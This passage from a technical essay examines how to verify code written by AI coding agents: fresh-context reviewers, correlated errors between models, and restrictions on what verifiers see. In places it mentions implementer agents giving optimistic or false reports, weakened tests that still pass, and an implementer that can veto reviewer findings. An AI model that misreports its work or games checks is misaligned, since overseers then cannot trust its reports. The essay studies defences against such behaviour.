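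This decision matters because the excluded run had an unusually low F1 of 19.4%. With it, the advantage of a fresh session over a single same-session review is statistically significant (p = 0.043 after correcting for three comparisons). Without it, p is 0.26, so a difference this large could easily arise by chance. The advantage over a fresh reviewer with the original request also falls just short of significance, at p = 0.057.

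Only the advantage over a second same-session review survived (p = 0.004), and the two conditions scored the same in the third run. The artifacts were in Korean, and the same-session reviewers also wrote in Korean, while the fresh ones wrote in English. The model may reason better in English, which would favour the fresh sessions, but the scoring program compared keywords with Korean descriptions of the errors, which would count against them. Nobody knows which effect was larger.

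The remaining runs may be unsound too, since they also lack raw output. The study is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it tests one model. It supports a modest preference for using a fresh session for a second review, but it does not establish that a fresh reviewer beats a single review by the session that did the work.

### Cognition's two positions

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reports good results from a reviewer that isn't shown the specification. In *Multi-Agents*, Cognition co-founder Yan (2026) writes that Devin Review finds an average of two bugs in each pull request that Devin has written. About 58% of them are severe, a category that includes logic errors, missing edge cases and security vulnerabilities. Yan says the technique works best when the coding and reviewing agents share no context beforehand. The reviewer starts from the diff,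 looks up anything else it needs in the repository, and infers the code's purpose from the code itself.

Yan considers the missing specification an advantage, because the reviewer can question things that the coding agent accepted on the user's word. If a user asks for an insecure design, the coding agent may build it, and a reviewer that has never seen the request may object. This would catch some errors in S itself. But a verifier that has S can question it too, as Sion and April's did when it asked whether an empty retry key is valid.

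The figures come from the company that sells the product, and Yan publishes no comparison with a reviewer that shared the implementer's context or had the specification. Two bugs per pull request also can't be converted into a detection rate, because the total number of bugs is unknown. Yan says the system often goes through several rounds and finds new bugs in each, which suggests that a single round misses some, unless the repairs introduced the new ones.

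After each review, Devin decides which findings to act on, based on what it knows of the user's instructions and earlier decisions. Yan considers this step crucial because it keeps the agents from looping, disobeying the user or doing unrequested work. But it gives the implementer a veto, which IEEE's definition of managerial independence rules out. Suppose the reviewer of the payment service reports that a retry after a new login charges the customer again. An implementer that believes the key belongs to the session could dismiss this as intended behaviour, and its misreading would survive even though the reviewer had found the effect. The implementer might instead reread the second rule and correct itself. Yan gives no figures on how often Devin rejects valid findings.

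Ten months earlier, the company had given very different advice. Yan (2025), in *Don’t Build Multi-Agents*, told developers to share context between agents, including full records of their work and not just individual messages. In one example, a clone of the game Flappy Bird, the agent responsible for the background misunderstands its part and draws scenery from Super Mario Bros, while another makes a bird that does not fit the game. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems*, a write-up of a session with Yan, also says that subagents should see everything the main agent saw.

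The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The 2025 advice was mainly about agents that build parts of one product, where each agent's unstated decisions can clash with another's. A reviewer that only reports problems makes no such decisions. In the 2026 article, Cognition still recommends sharing the full context when a coding agent asks a stronger model for advice, but it now gives a reviewer none of that history.

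In the older article, Yan also argued that copying the original task to each subagent is not enough, because the user and the agent have usually exchanged several messages since then, and any detail may affect how to interpret the task. If the shop's owner had stated the second payment rule in a later message, a verifier that received only the original request would have an incomplete S. It would also need the owner's later messages, without the implementer's replies.

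### Why a fresh context might help

*Cross-Context Review* and Yan suggest that a fresh reviewer might find more errors because it has not seen the implementer's reasoning and so has less to anchor on. It also has less text to process, and it reads the code as somebody else's work instead of its own.

A fresh context may help by reducing anchoring. The worse result of the second same-session review fits this explanation, since that reviewer could see its own earlier findings. But Song had planted the errors, so the production history probably contained no argument for them. The experiment may therefore understate how strongly an implementer's reasoning can anchor a reviewer.

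Reviewing in a fresh context shortens the input, and language models often do worse on long inputs. Song estimates that a production session often exceeds 50,000 tokens, while a fresh review needs about 5,000. *Cross-Context Review* cites one study in which models made poor use of information in the middle of a long text, and another, by the company Chroma, in which 18 models performed worse as the input grew. Yan gives the same reason for Devin Review: after hours of reading files, running commands and fixing errors, the coding agent has so much in its context that it may overlook an important detail.

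This is plausible, but neither Song nor Yan tested it separately. Researchers could do so by adding 45,000 tokens of unrelated text to a fresh session. If the reviewer then did as badly as one in the production session, length alone would be enough to explain the poor performance.

**Work that is no longer the model's own.** This explanation has the best controlled evidence, although it comes from mathematics and logic, not code. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in a model's own reply or in the user's message. In the simplest case, the question was 1 + 1 and the planted answer was 3. The model pointed out the mistake in the user's message but ended its turn without correcting the one in its own reply.

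Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

The measure compares the share of final answers that are right when the error is in the model's reply with the share that are right when the error is in the user's message. It equals 1 − (first share / second share).

If a model corrects 80 of 100 errors in the user's message but only 28 of 100 in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. A model that corrected both equally often would score zero. The average over 14 open models was 64.5%. The errors were the same in both places, so the models often left errors in their own replies that they were able to correct.

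Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the problem to training on polished answers, which rarely show anyone noticing a mistake and correcting it. Training one model further on 5,306 examples with such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%.

All 14 models were non-reasoning models. In reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the blind spot was small or even negative. Most current coding agents use reasoning models, so the blind spot is probably much smaller in them. Tsui's models also had to correct themselves in the middle of a reply, without a request for review. A same-session reviewer is explicitly asked to look for errors, which may have much the same effect as "Wait".

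Tsui also looked at errors that models had made on their own. When these errors appeared in the user's message, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. This is a lower bound on the share they had the knowledge to catch, but it is far below the 64.5% measured with planted errors, so one can't conclude that a fresh session recovers two thirds of the errors an implementer misses.

*Cross-Context Review* cannot show which of these explanations is right. All three predict that a fresh reviewer with the original request should beat a single same-session review, because it has a short input, no production history and no sign that the work is its own. That reviewer scored 3.3 points lower, though Song did not test the difference. Even the comparison that held up changes the history, the length of the input, the earlier review and the language at once.

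It is also unclear whether Song's same-session reviewers received the work as their own earlier output. Every review ran in a separate subprocess with its own context window, which suggests that these reviewers received a copy of the production history instead of continuing the session. If the copy arrived in a user message, the condition would not have triggered Tsui's blind spot.

### What the code alone does not reveal

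A reviewer without the specification can still find many errors in the payment service. If two copies of a payment arrive at the same moment, both may look for key k1 before either has stored it, and the customer pays twice. The reviewer can infer that this is a fault because the code is plainly meant to prevent double charges. It can also notice if the payment handler looks up keys by session while the refund handler looks them up by user, a mismatch that is either a fault or at least needs an explanation.

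The misreading leaves no such trace if the implementer applied it consistently. Every handler uses the session, the comments describe this, and the tests pass. Like a verifier that has only the implementer's summary, this reviewer cannot tell a fault from a deliberate choice. Neither a shorter context nor a complete absence of anchoring would help, because the fact the reviewer needs is not in the code.

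Omissions are even harder to catch. If the implementer had never built the retry keys, the diff would show a payment handler that takes an amount and charges the card. The code would work as written and contain nothing about retries. A reviewer might suggest protection against double charges as an improvement, but it would not know that the shop had required it. This is a serious limitation because most of the faulty patches in Guo and colleagues' study left out something requested in the issue.

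*Cross-Context Review* is itself a small example of the same problem. Song had an early draft reviewed twice in fresh sessions. The first review found 15 errors, and the second found 10 more, all in the references, including seven entries with wrong or invented author names. The first published version still gave figures that do not appear in Tsui's paper, saying that Tsui's blind spot rises from 45.2% to 79.2% as tasks become harder. Nothing in the draft contradicted these figures, so a reviewer had to open Tsui's paper to find the error.

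## Errors the implementer and the verifier share, and the use of a different model

A verifier that starts in a fresh context with the full specification may still misread it in the same way as the implementer, even if it has seen nothing the implementer wrote. The faulty program then matches the verifier's reading of the specification, so it passes.

### How a fresh verifier repeats a misreading

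Suppose the shop had written its second payment rule as "The retry key belongs to the login," using "login" to mean the customer's account. The implementer takes "login" to mean the act of logging in, so it ties the key to the session. A verifier that interprets the word the same way will log in again, resend the payment, see a second charge of 40 euros and consider it correct.

Two agents can also misread a clear rule in the same way. Language models learn from much of the same public text, so they can pick up the same habits and errors. If most of the example code they learned from kept such keys with the session, both might treat the keys as session-bound and miss a rule that requires something else. If the implementer and the verifier are the same model, they share everything learned in training, even when the verifier starts in a fresh session without the earlier conversation.

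Rewriting the sentence would remove the ambiguity whichever models the shop uses. Using a different model for the verifier might help with habits and beliefs shared with the implementer, depending on how different the two models are. Sion and April call this model independence, and their study includes a verifier from another provider.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers once relied on similar independence between human programmers. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and takes the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability assumes that the versions fail independently, meaning that if one version fails on an input, the others are no more likely to fail on it.

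Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave the same specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked in Pascal and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests, which differed between programs so that they would not filter out a common fault.

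Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their output with that of a reference program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99.03% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently at their individual rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

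About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) lists shared interpretations of an ambiguous specification among the causes of the 1986 result. Knight and Leveson, however, had corrected the specification with the help of an earlier experiment, and they thought none of the common faults came from ambiguity or a gap in it. They suspected that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people into the same mistakes.

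The experiment used one problem and fairly small programs, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold beyond these. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complain that these critics described their work inaccurately.

The result matters for verification too, although the experiment had no verifiers. Some engineers had proposed testing critical software by running two versions and accepting the output whenever they agreed, so that nobody had to work out the correct results. A verifier that derives its expected results from its own reading of S relies on much the same assumption, that agreement means the output is correct.

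### How correlation changes the number of shared errors

Let p₁ be the probability that the implementer gets a requirement wrong, p₂ the probability that the verifier does, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The probability that both get the same requirement wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the probability that both agents are wrong if their errors are independent. The second adds the effect of correlation, and the square root is the product of the two standard deviations. If each agent is wrong on 20% of requirements, the first term is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and the square root is 0.16. A correlation of 0.5 then gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, three times the figure for independent errors.

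The table applies this to 100 requirements, 20 of which the implementer gets wrong. It assumes the verifier catches an error whenever it understands the requirement correctly.

| Correlation ρ | Both wrong | Implementer's errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 of 20 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 12 of 20 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 of 20 |

The formula counts requirements that both agents get wrong, even if they get them wrong in different ways. When their errors differ, the verifier may still reject the program, though for a bad reason.

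A more capable verifier can reduce shared errors as much as a more independent one. Suppose the correlation stays at 0.5 but the verifier gets only 10% of requirements wrong. Both agents are then wrong on 8% of requirements (0.02 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.08). A verifier that is still wrong 20% of the time but has a correlation of only 0.25 also gives 8%. Someone who replaced the verifier and saw shared errors fall from 12% to 8% couldn't tell from that drop whether the new verifier was more capable or more independent.

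No published study appears to have measured the correlation between an implementer's misreadings of the specification and a verifier's. The nearest evidence comes from studies of models that write the same program or answer the same questions.

### Coding agents on the 1986 specification

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with the original specification in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They tried 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of these, 27 did not fail on any of a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

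Ron and colleagues also calculated the correlation between failures (ρ in the formula above) for each pair of programs, which was possible only when both programs had failed at least once. Among these pairs, 87 of 158 (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs when the programs came from different coding agents, compared with 34 of 52 (65%) when they came from the same agent.

Most of the common failures came from deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), a circle of radius 5 is enough, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, a program with this fault wrongly reports that the points don't fit. A verifier that made the same mistake would treat the same wrong answer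 as correct. This requirement is clear, but Ron and colleagues trace a smaller group of failures to an ambiguity about comparing angles.

Combining programs still helped. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one very poor program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures.

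Nogueira and colleagues ran a broader test of combining programs, using twelve models and 224 programming-contest problems. A majority vote among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible improvement. Varying the prompt made almost no difference, with 44% for mixed prompts and 42% for a single prompt. This gives some reason to doubt that new instructions make the same model an independent verifier, although the prompts asked for code, not reviews. Most of the twelve models were small or several generations old.

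Adding more tests doesn't solve the problem if they tend to miss the same errors. Ma and colleagues estimate that if the average correlation between tests is ρ, even an unlimited number of them detects only about as much as 1/ρ independent tests. If each test has a 10% chance of exposing an error and the correlation is 0.1, detection levels off at about 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. In their experiments with randomly generated inputs, detection did level off below 100%. They also found that errors in model-written programs were closely clustered, while people's errors were much more varied.

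### How often different models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. It looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two good models will agree on many correct answers.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if models chose wrong answers at random |
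|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33.3% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. This complicates the choice of a verifier, because the strongest model from another company may also be one whose errors most resemble the implementer's.

Kim and colleagues also had some models judge the others' answers. The judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves. A verifier that misreads the specification in the same way as the implementer likewise accepts the wrong code.

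Some of this agreement may come from faulty questions or answer keys rather than shared errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer marked wrong. For six of them, the answer key was wrong or the question had more than one correct answer. Such cases were rare, but an incorrect test oracle could similarly make independent programs appear to share an error.

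Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, so models with nothing in common could agree more often than if they guessed at random. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by using other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and still found more agreement on wrong answers than chance would explain.

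They then looked for a measure of difference that would predict which models fail together. They collected the models' answers to unrelated open-ended questions and compressed them in pairs, since two texts with similar patterns compress better together. They adjusted the measure to reflect the order of the characters, not just their frequency. Excess agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the most different, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

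The link remained after Tieman and Markou controlled for the models' capability and for how similar their answers were in meaning, but it was weak, with a rank correlation of −0.216. Their results suggest that differences between models reduce shared errors, but that using models from different companies does not guarantee those differences. They did not test whether choosing models for those differences improves verification.

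### Cross-model review of the same 30 artifacts

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) reused the 30 artifacts and 150 planted errors from *Cross-Context Review*, along with four sets of reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, the model that produced the artifacts. Song then had three outside models review the artifacts, each with and without the original request. With the four existing sets, this made ten conditions, each with three reviews of every artifact, or 900 sessions.

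Song excluded 44 sessions from the main analysis. Thirty were the same-session reviews whose records could not be confirmed, and 14 were outside-model sessions that had crashed, timed out or returned unreadable output. An earlier analysis had counted those 14 as reviews that found nothing.

The table shows the eight conditions in which the reviewer worked in a fresh session.

| Reviewer | F1 with the request | F1 without it | Recall with the request | Recall without it |
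|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 32.1% | 38.4% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8% | 29.0% | 24.9% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% | 27.0% | 20.0% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.8% | 28.6% | 21.8% | 27.1% |

GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, but its lead over a Claude reviewer that saw only the artifact was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work in the session that produced it (27.1%). Using a different model therefore brought no clear benefit on its own.

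Withholding the request raised the F1 of both Gemini models and made almost no difference to GPT-5.4's. Song did not test these changes for significance, and they depend partly on the exclusion of failed sessions. If those sessions count as reviews with no findings, F1 rises by 0.9 points for GPT-5.4, 2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Song suggests that a reviewer without the request has to judge the work on its merits and may notice faults that a comparison with the request would miss. The results are less consistent for the ten pieces of code alone. GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 37.2% with the request and 29.8% without it, while Claude scored 34.1% with it and 40.7% without it. Ten pieces are too few to explain this difference. The planted errors are the same as in the earlier experiment, so this comparison is also weak evidence about the value of a detailed specification.

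Song's main result compares pairs of reviews, all done without the request. In the first run, one Claude review found 56 of the 150 planted errors and one GPT-5.4 review found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two Claude reviews together found 64 (42.7%). The difference of 14 percentage points was statistically significant (p = 0.006 after correction, 95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0 points).

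A single GPT-5.4 review found as many errors as two Claude reviews together, so the mixed pair may have done better mainly because GPT-5.4 was the stronger reviewer. Song then compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews, leaving out one artifact because of a failed session. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The difference of 4.1 percentage points was not significant (p = 0.184, confidence interval −2.1 to 10.3).

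In the first run, Claude and GPT-5.4 both found 35 of the 85 errors that either of them found, an overlap of 41.2%. Averaged over pairs of sessions, the overlap was 52.2% between two Claude reviews without the request and 46.1% between Claude and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 did find somewhat different errors, but low overlap alone is weak evidence of independence. Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash overlapped least, at 36.5%, but Flash also found the fewest errors.

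In the first run, Claude missed 94 errors, GPT-5.4 missed 86, and both missed 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54. The correlation between their misses was about 0.31. This figure is for two reviewers missing the same errors, not for an implementer and a verifier misreading the same requirement. Some of the errors may also have been hard for any model to find. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

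These results call for caution, partly because Song compared the pairs only after the reviews were done. The headline figures, 56.7% of errors found by mixed pairs and 42.7% by pairs of Claude reviews, are also the highest from any run; the lowest were 44.7% and 30.0%. Two thirds of Claude's reviews in the first run were in English, so the Korean keyword matching may have missed some of their correct findings. GPT-5.4 ran in a coding tool that could read files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. It may therefore have had access to the answer files, although none of its findings mentioned them.

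Outside reviewers also made mistakes. Using a keyword count, Song attributed 187 of their 1,995 false alarms to the reviewer's own training. In 136 of these, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool associated with Claude did not exist. When Song repeated the comparison on older models' published results from another benchmark, a mixed pair found 0.5 points more errors than two same-model reviews, which was not a detectable difference.

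### Separating difference from capability

Claude wrote all of the artifacts in Song's experiment. If GPT-5.4 finds more errors in them, it may have different blind spots from Claude, or it may be a better reviewer of anyone's work. Song acknowledges this and proposes an experiment that varies the author, the reviewer and the context separately.

The simplest version needs two models, A and B. Each writes programs and reviews the programs from both. The invented detection rates below show two possible results.

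| Reviewer | If only capability matters: A's programs | If only capability matters: B's programs | If only difference matters: A's programs | If only difference matters: B's programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Model B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% |

If B is simply the better reviewer, having the other model review gains 20 points on A's programs and loses 20 on B's, for an average of zero. If the benefit comes from the models being different, having the other model review gains 20 points on both. Only the results on B's programs can therefore distinguish the two explanations.

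Real results would probably show some of each. Even a gain on both sets of programs would not prove that the models misread the specification differently, since a model might accept code in its own style more readily. Researchers would also need several models of each strength, because any two might happen to be unusually similar or different.

The choice of errors matters as well. Song's errors were planted, so an outside reviewer had no shared misreading to avoid.

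Researchers could study shared misreadings by giving models specifications with requirements known to be easy to misread, such as "The retry key belongs to the login", and planting no errors in the programs the models write. Each verifier could write down the results it expects before it sees the program, and the researchers could compare its reading of every requirement with the implementer's. This would give them p₁, p₂ and the rate of shared errors, which they could use to calculate the correlation for each pair of models.

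## Restricting and ordering what the verifier sees

Having a verifier write down its expected results before it sees the program would help researchers, and it is also a practical way to run an ordinary check. Other restrictions similarly keep some material from the verifier or the implementer, either throughout the check or until a certain point.

### Six restrictions

| Restriction | Who goes without what | For how long | Error it addresses |
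|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on the original specification unedited | The verifier gets no extract or paraphrase in its place | The whole check | A requirement that a hand-off dropped or reworded |
| Hold back the implementer's summary | The verifier doesn't see the summary | The whole check, or until it has recorded a first verdict | A misreading that the summary passes on, or a claim that sways the verdict |
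| Write and freeze tests before reading the code | The verifier doesn't see the code or the implementer's tests | Until its own tests are final | Expected results copied from faulty code |
| Give read-only access | The verifier can't edit the program | The whole check | Repairs that nobody checks |
| Rerun the evidence | The implementer gets no credit for the results it reports | Until the verifier has reproduced them | False or outdated claims about tests |
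| Return counterexamples only | The implementer doesn't see the verifier's tests | Every round of repair | Code written to pass particular tests |

For the payment service, a check that uses all six could run like this:

1. The verifier receives both payment rules word for word, and instructions for calling the service. It gets no code and no summary.
2. It writes a test that pays 40 euros with key k1, logs in again, resends the payment and expects one transaction. The system then locks the test.
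3. The verifier gets a read-only copy of the code and the implementer's tests. It reruns those tests and may add its own, for example for two copies of a payment that arrive at the same moment, but it can't change the locked one.
4. The system runs all the verifier's tests, and the resent payment creates a second transaction.
5. The verifier records its verdict. The implementer receives the sequence of requests, the two transactions and the rule they break, but no test code and no suggested repair.
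6. The verifier may now read the summary and check its claims. It should withdraw a finding only if the specification or a new test result gives it a reason to.

Locking the test at step 2 keeps the verifier from changing its expected result to match the session-keyed lookup. The lock does not help if the verifier misreads the rule, because the verifier would then lock in the wrong expected result.

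At step 5, the implementer could still write a special case for the one counterexample it has seen, but it can't fit its code to hidden tests. The verifier doesn't make the repair itself because someone else would then have to check its work.

A test writer can also use the code to choose inputs but ignore it when writing the expected results. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) took tests whose inputs made a faulty program and a correct one behave differently, kept the inputs, and had a model write new expected results from the plain-English description. This method would keep the useful second login in the earlier test that demanded two transactions, and replace the wrong number. An ordinary verifier has no correct program to help it choose inputs, but it can still rewrite the expected results.

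Some direct evidence supports withholding the implementer's prose from the verifier. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Agrees Too Much* that removing the descriptions of code changes restored detection in all affected cases.

### Who saw what in Sion and April's experiment

Sion and April tested several of these restrictions together on three small Python services, each with ten written requirements. They wrote the specification, hidden tests and 14 seeded faults for one service, which handled documents and payments. Two models that took no other part in the experiment, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Qwen 3.7-Plus, wrote the same materials for the other two services, which handled room booking (17 faults) and equipment loans (15 faults).

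Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times, for 15 runs in total. It received the specification and a few visible tests, wrote its own tests, and had up to five rounds to make all the tests pass. In each run, all five conditions started from the same program. The percentages are the share of seeded faults that each set of tests detected.

| Who wrote the tests | What the test writer saw | Documents and payments | Room booking | Equipment loans | Average |
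|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The implementer | Specification, visible tests, code and its own session | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| Claude in a fresh context | Specification and the name of the class to test | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% |
| Claude in a fresh context | Specification and code | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Claude in a fresh context, in two phases | Specification first, then also the code | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
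| GPT-5.5 in a fresh context, in two phases | Specification first, then also the code | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

In the two-phase conditions, the verifier finalized its first tests before it saw the code. Verifiers with the code also received up to six mutants (copies of the program with one small change each) that their tests had failed to catch, and could then add tests for them. When a verifier's test failed on the implementer's program, the implementer received a counterexample without the test code and could reject any counterexample that contradicted the specification. This could continue for up to three rounds.

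Sion and April registered two comparisons before they ran the experiment. For each of the 46 faults, they compared how often it was detected under two conditions over the five runs.

- **Two-phase Claude against the implementer's tests:** 11 faults favoured the verifier, one favoured the implementer and 34 were ties. If neither had an advantage, a split this uneven among 12 faults would happen about 0.6% of the time (p = 0.006).
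- **Two-phase Claude against two-phase GPT-5.5:** 13 faults favoured Claude, none favoured GPT-5.5 and 33 were ties (p = 0.0005). With only one model from each provider, a difference in capability could explain this.

The verifier's tests also outperformed the implementer's on the two services that other models had written. They did better on seven faults and worse on none (p = 0.016), but all seven were in the room booking service. On the equipment loans service, every set of tests by Claude found the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

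Two of the seeded faults closely match the payment example. One tied the retry key to the session instead of the user, and the other did the same to the marker that tracks a user's place in a long list. The implementer had handled the key and the marker correctly in every run but had never tested either. Its tests therefore missed the faults in all ten cases (two faults in each of five runs), and the two-phase verifier caught six.

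### What the experiment can't separate

Besides a fresh context, the two-phase verifier had a second turn at writing tests, guided by the mutants. The implementer had no such help, and nobody knows how many more faults it would have caught with that help in its own session. The verifier that worked from the specification alone also lacked this help and still averaged 90.6%, but Sion and April did not register a test of that difference.

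They conclude that tests written from the specification account for most detections. The two-phase Claude condition had 220 detections, counting each fault once per run. Of these, 27 came from the early tests alone, seven from the later tests alone, and 186 from both. However, a verifier that had the code from the start found more faults than one that never saw it (93.7% against 90.6%), so the experiment provides no evidence that hiding the code raises detection.

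Freezing the tests first could hardly have helped in this experiment, because the implementer's final program was correct in all 15 runs under every condition. Correct code is a reliable guide to the expected results, as Huang and colleagues' figures showed earlier. Freezing the tests first should matter most when the code contains a misreading of the specification.

The verifier didn't see an implementer's summary in any condition either. The study therefore can't isolate the effect of a summary or show how often these verifiers would have caught a real misreading.

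In Sion and April's wider proposal, a person would approve a document before anyone writes code, listing what the verifier must demonstrate for each requirement. At the end, the verifier would write a report on what it had and had not verified, and a person would decide whether to release. The experiment tested neither the document nor the report.

### Questions that a verifier asks before it sees the code

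Writing tests from the specification alone helped reveal gaps in the specification. Sion and April had left five points open in the documents and payments service, including the empty retry key. The verifier that saw only the specification asked about the empty key in three of five runs, and the two-phase Claude verifier asked in all five. Neither the implementer nor the verifier that had the code from the start ever asked about it.

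A likely reason is that a test for an empty key needs an expected result. If the rules don't give one, a verifier without the code has to notice the gap, whereas one with the code can use whatever the program does as the expected result. But seeing the specification first isn't enough, because GPT-5.5 also did and never raised the question.

### What deployed verifiers receive

Spotify uses coding agents to make changes across thousands of software components. According to Spotify's *Background Coding Agents*, a judge model receives the diff and the original prompt after other tools have built the code and run its tests. The page lists no summary among the judge's inputs. The coding agent can call the tools but has no information about what they check or how.

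Across thousands of sessions, the judge rejected the agent's work about a quarter of the time, and the agent corrected it in half of those cases. The judge most often rejected work because the agent had done something the prompt did not ask for. Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge, so the rejection rate doesn't show how many objections were right or how many faulty changes the judge accepted.

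Vercel's *Give the Branch a Fresh Reviewer*, a lesson from a course for developers, gives the verifier the original issue, the approved specification, the acceptance criteria, the branch name and the implementer's evidence, but not the implementer's private reasoning. The verifier works on a separate copy of the code, which it must not edit. It may use the implementer's evidence to decide where to look, but it has to rerun the checks and judge every criterion itself. After two unsuccessful rounds of revision, a person takes over.

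In one exercise in the lesson, the developer weakens a test so that it no longer covers uppercase text. The weakened test still passes and would pass again if the verifier reran it. To find the problem, the verifier has to compare the test with the acceptance criteria. Rerunning tests therefore protects against false claims about results, but not against tests that check too little. Vercel gives no rejection rate for this design.

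*WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rebuilds real websites so that other agents can practise on them. The specification consists of recordings of the original site and a list of required pages and workflows. One agent builds a copy and tests it. The system then freezes the copy, and a verifier in a separate context runs it again and compares it with the recordings. The verifier can't edit the code. It also reads the builder's construction reports, so it is not independent of the builder's account.

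The builder had passed its own copy in 219 of the recorded cases. The verifier passed 56 of these, failed 139 and could not judge 24 because the original site had blocked access. The 139 failures may overstate the verifier's success, since Xie and colleagues found concrete evidence of a defect in only 39 of them. They could confirm that the builder and the verifier had checked exactly the same thing on the same version in only one of those 39. In that case, the builder had reported no broken images or requests to outside servers, and the verifier found both.

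The system's response to a disagreement also depends on what the recordings show. If they clearly show that the copy is wrong, the builder has to repair it. If they are inconclusive, the system collects more evidence from the original site. A verifier of ordinary software could likewise ask whoever wrote an unclear rule what it means, instead of choosing an interpretation and rejecting the code.

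### Prompts that tell the verifier not to trust the report

Some published prompts show the verifier the implementer's report but warn against trusting it. *spec-reviewer* (2026) has a section headed "Do Not Trust Reports", which says that such reports may be incomplete, inaccurate or optimistic. It tells the reviewer not to accept the implementer's interpretation of the requirements, and to compare the code with the requirements line by line.

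Superpowers, a published set of workflows for coding agents, takes a similar approach. Its specification reviewer works before a separate code-quality reviewer, according to slides from UT Austin. An audit of the prompt templates, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *subagent-driven-development* (2026), lists the task requirements and the implementer's report as the specification reviewer's two inputs. A later Gen Agent Trust Hub audit describes this reviewer as checking the requirements without trusting reports.

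Another published prompt, also called *spec-reviewer*, instead gives its reviewer the design documents and the code but nothing from the implementer's session.

A warning leaves the verifier free to use the report, but the report may still sway it. None of these sources reports whether the warning works. With a warning, the verifier might become more likely to reject any code, correct or not. It would then catch more faulty code without its judgement improving.

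### False oracles and blocked programs

Independent tests can give wrong results, as they did in Sion and April's experiment. Their harness, the program that ran the tests, called every test function without arguments, so tests that needed arguments crashed on every program, including the correct reference version. This accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that at first seemed invalid. An implementer exposed the defect by rejecting the resulting counterexamples and explaining that they came from errors in how the tests had been called.

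The detection figures exclude tests that crashed, so the harness defect could only have lowered them. When Sion and April rescored the same tests with the repaired harness, the two-phase Claude verifier had 221 of 230 possible detections and the implementer had 196. The comparison between them became 11 faults to none in the verifier's favor (p = 0.001).

The effect on release decisions was much larger. Suppose a project blocks a program whenever any of the verifier's tests fails. This rule would have blocked the following numbers of correct programs out of 15:

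| Who wrote the tests | With the defect | With the harness repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, specification only | 13 | 6 |
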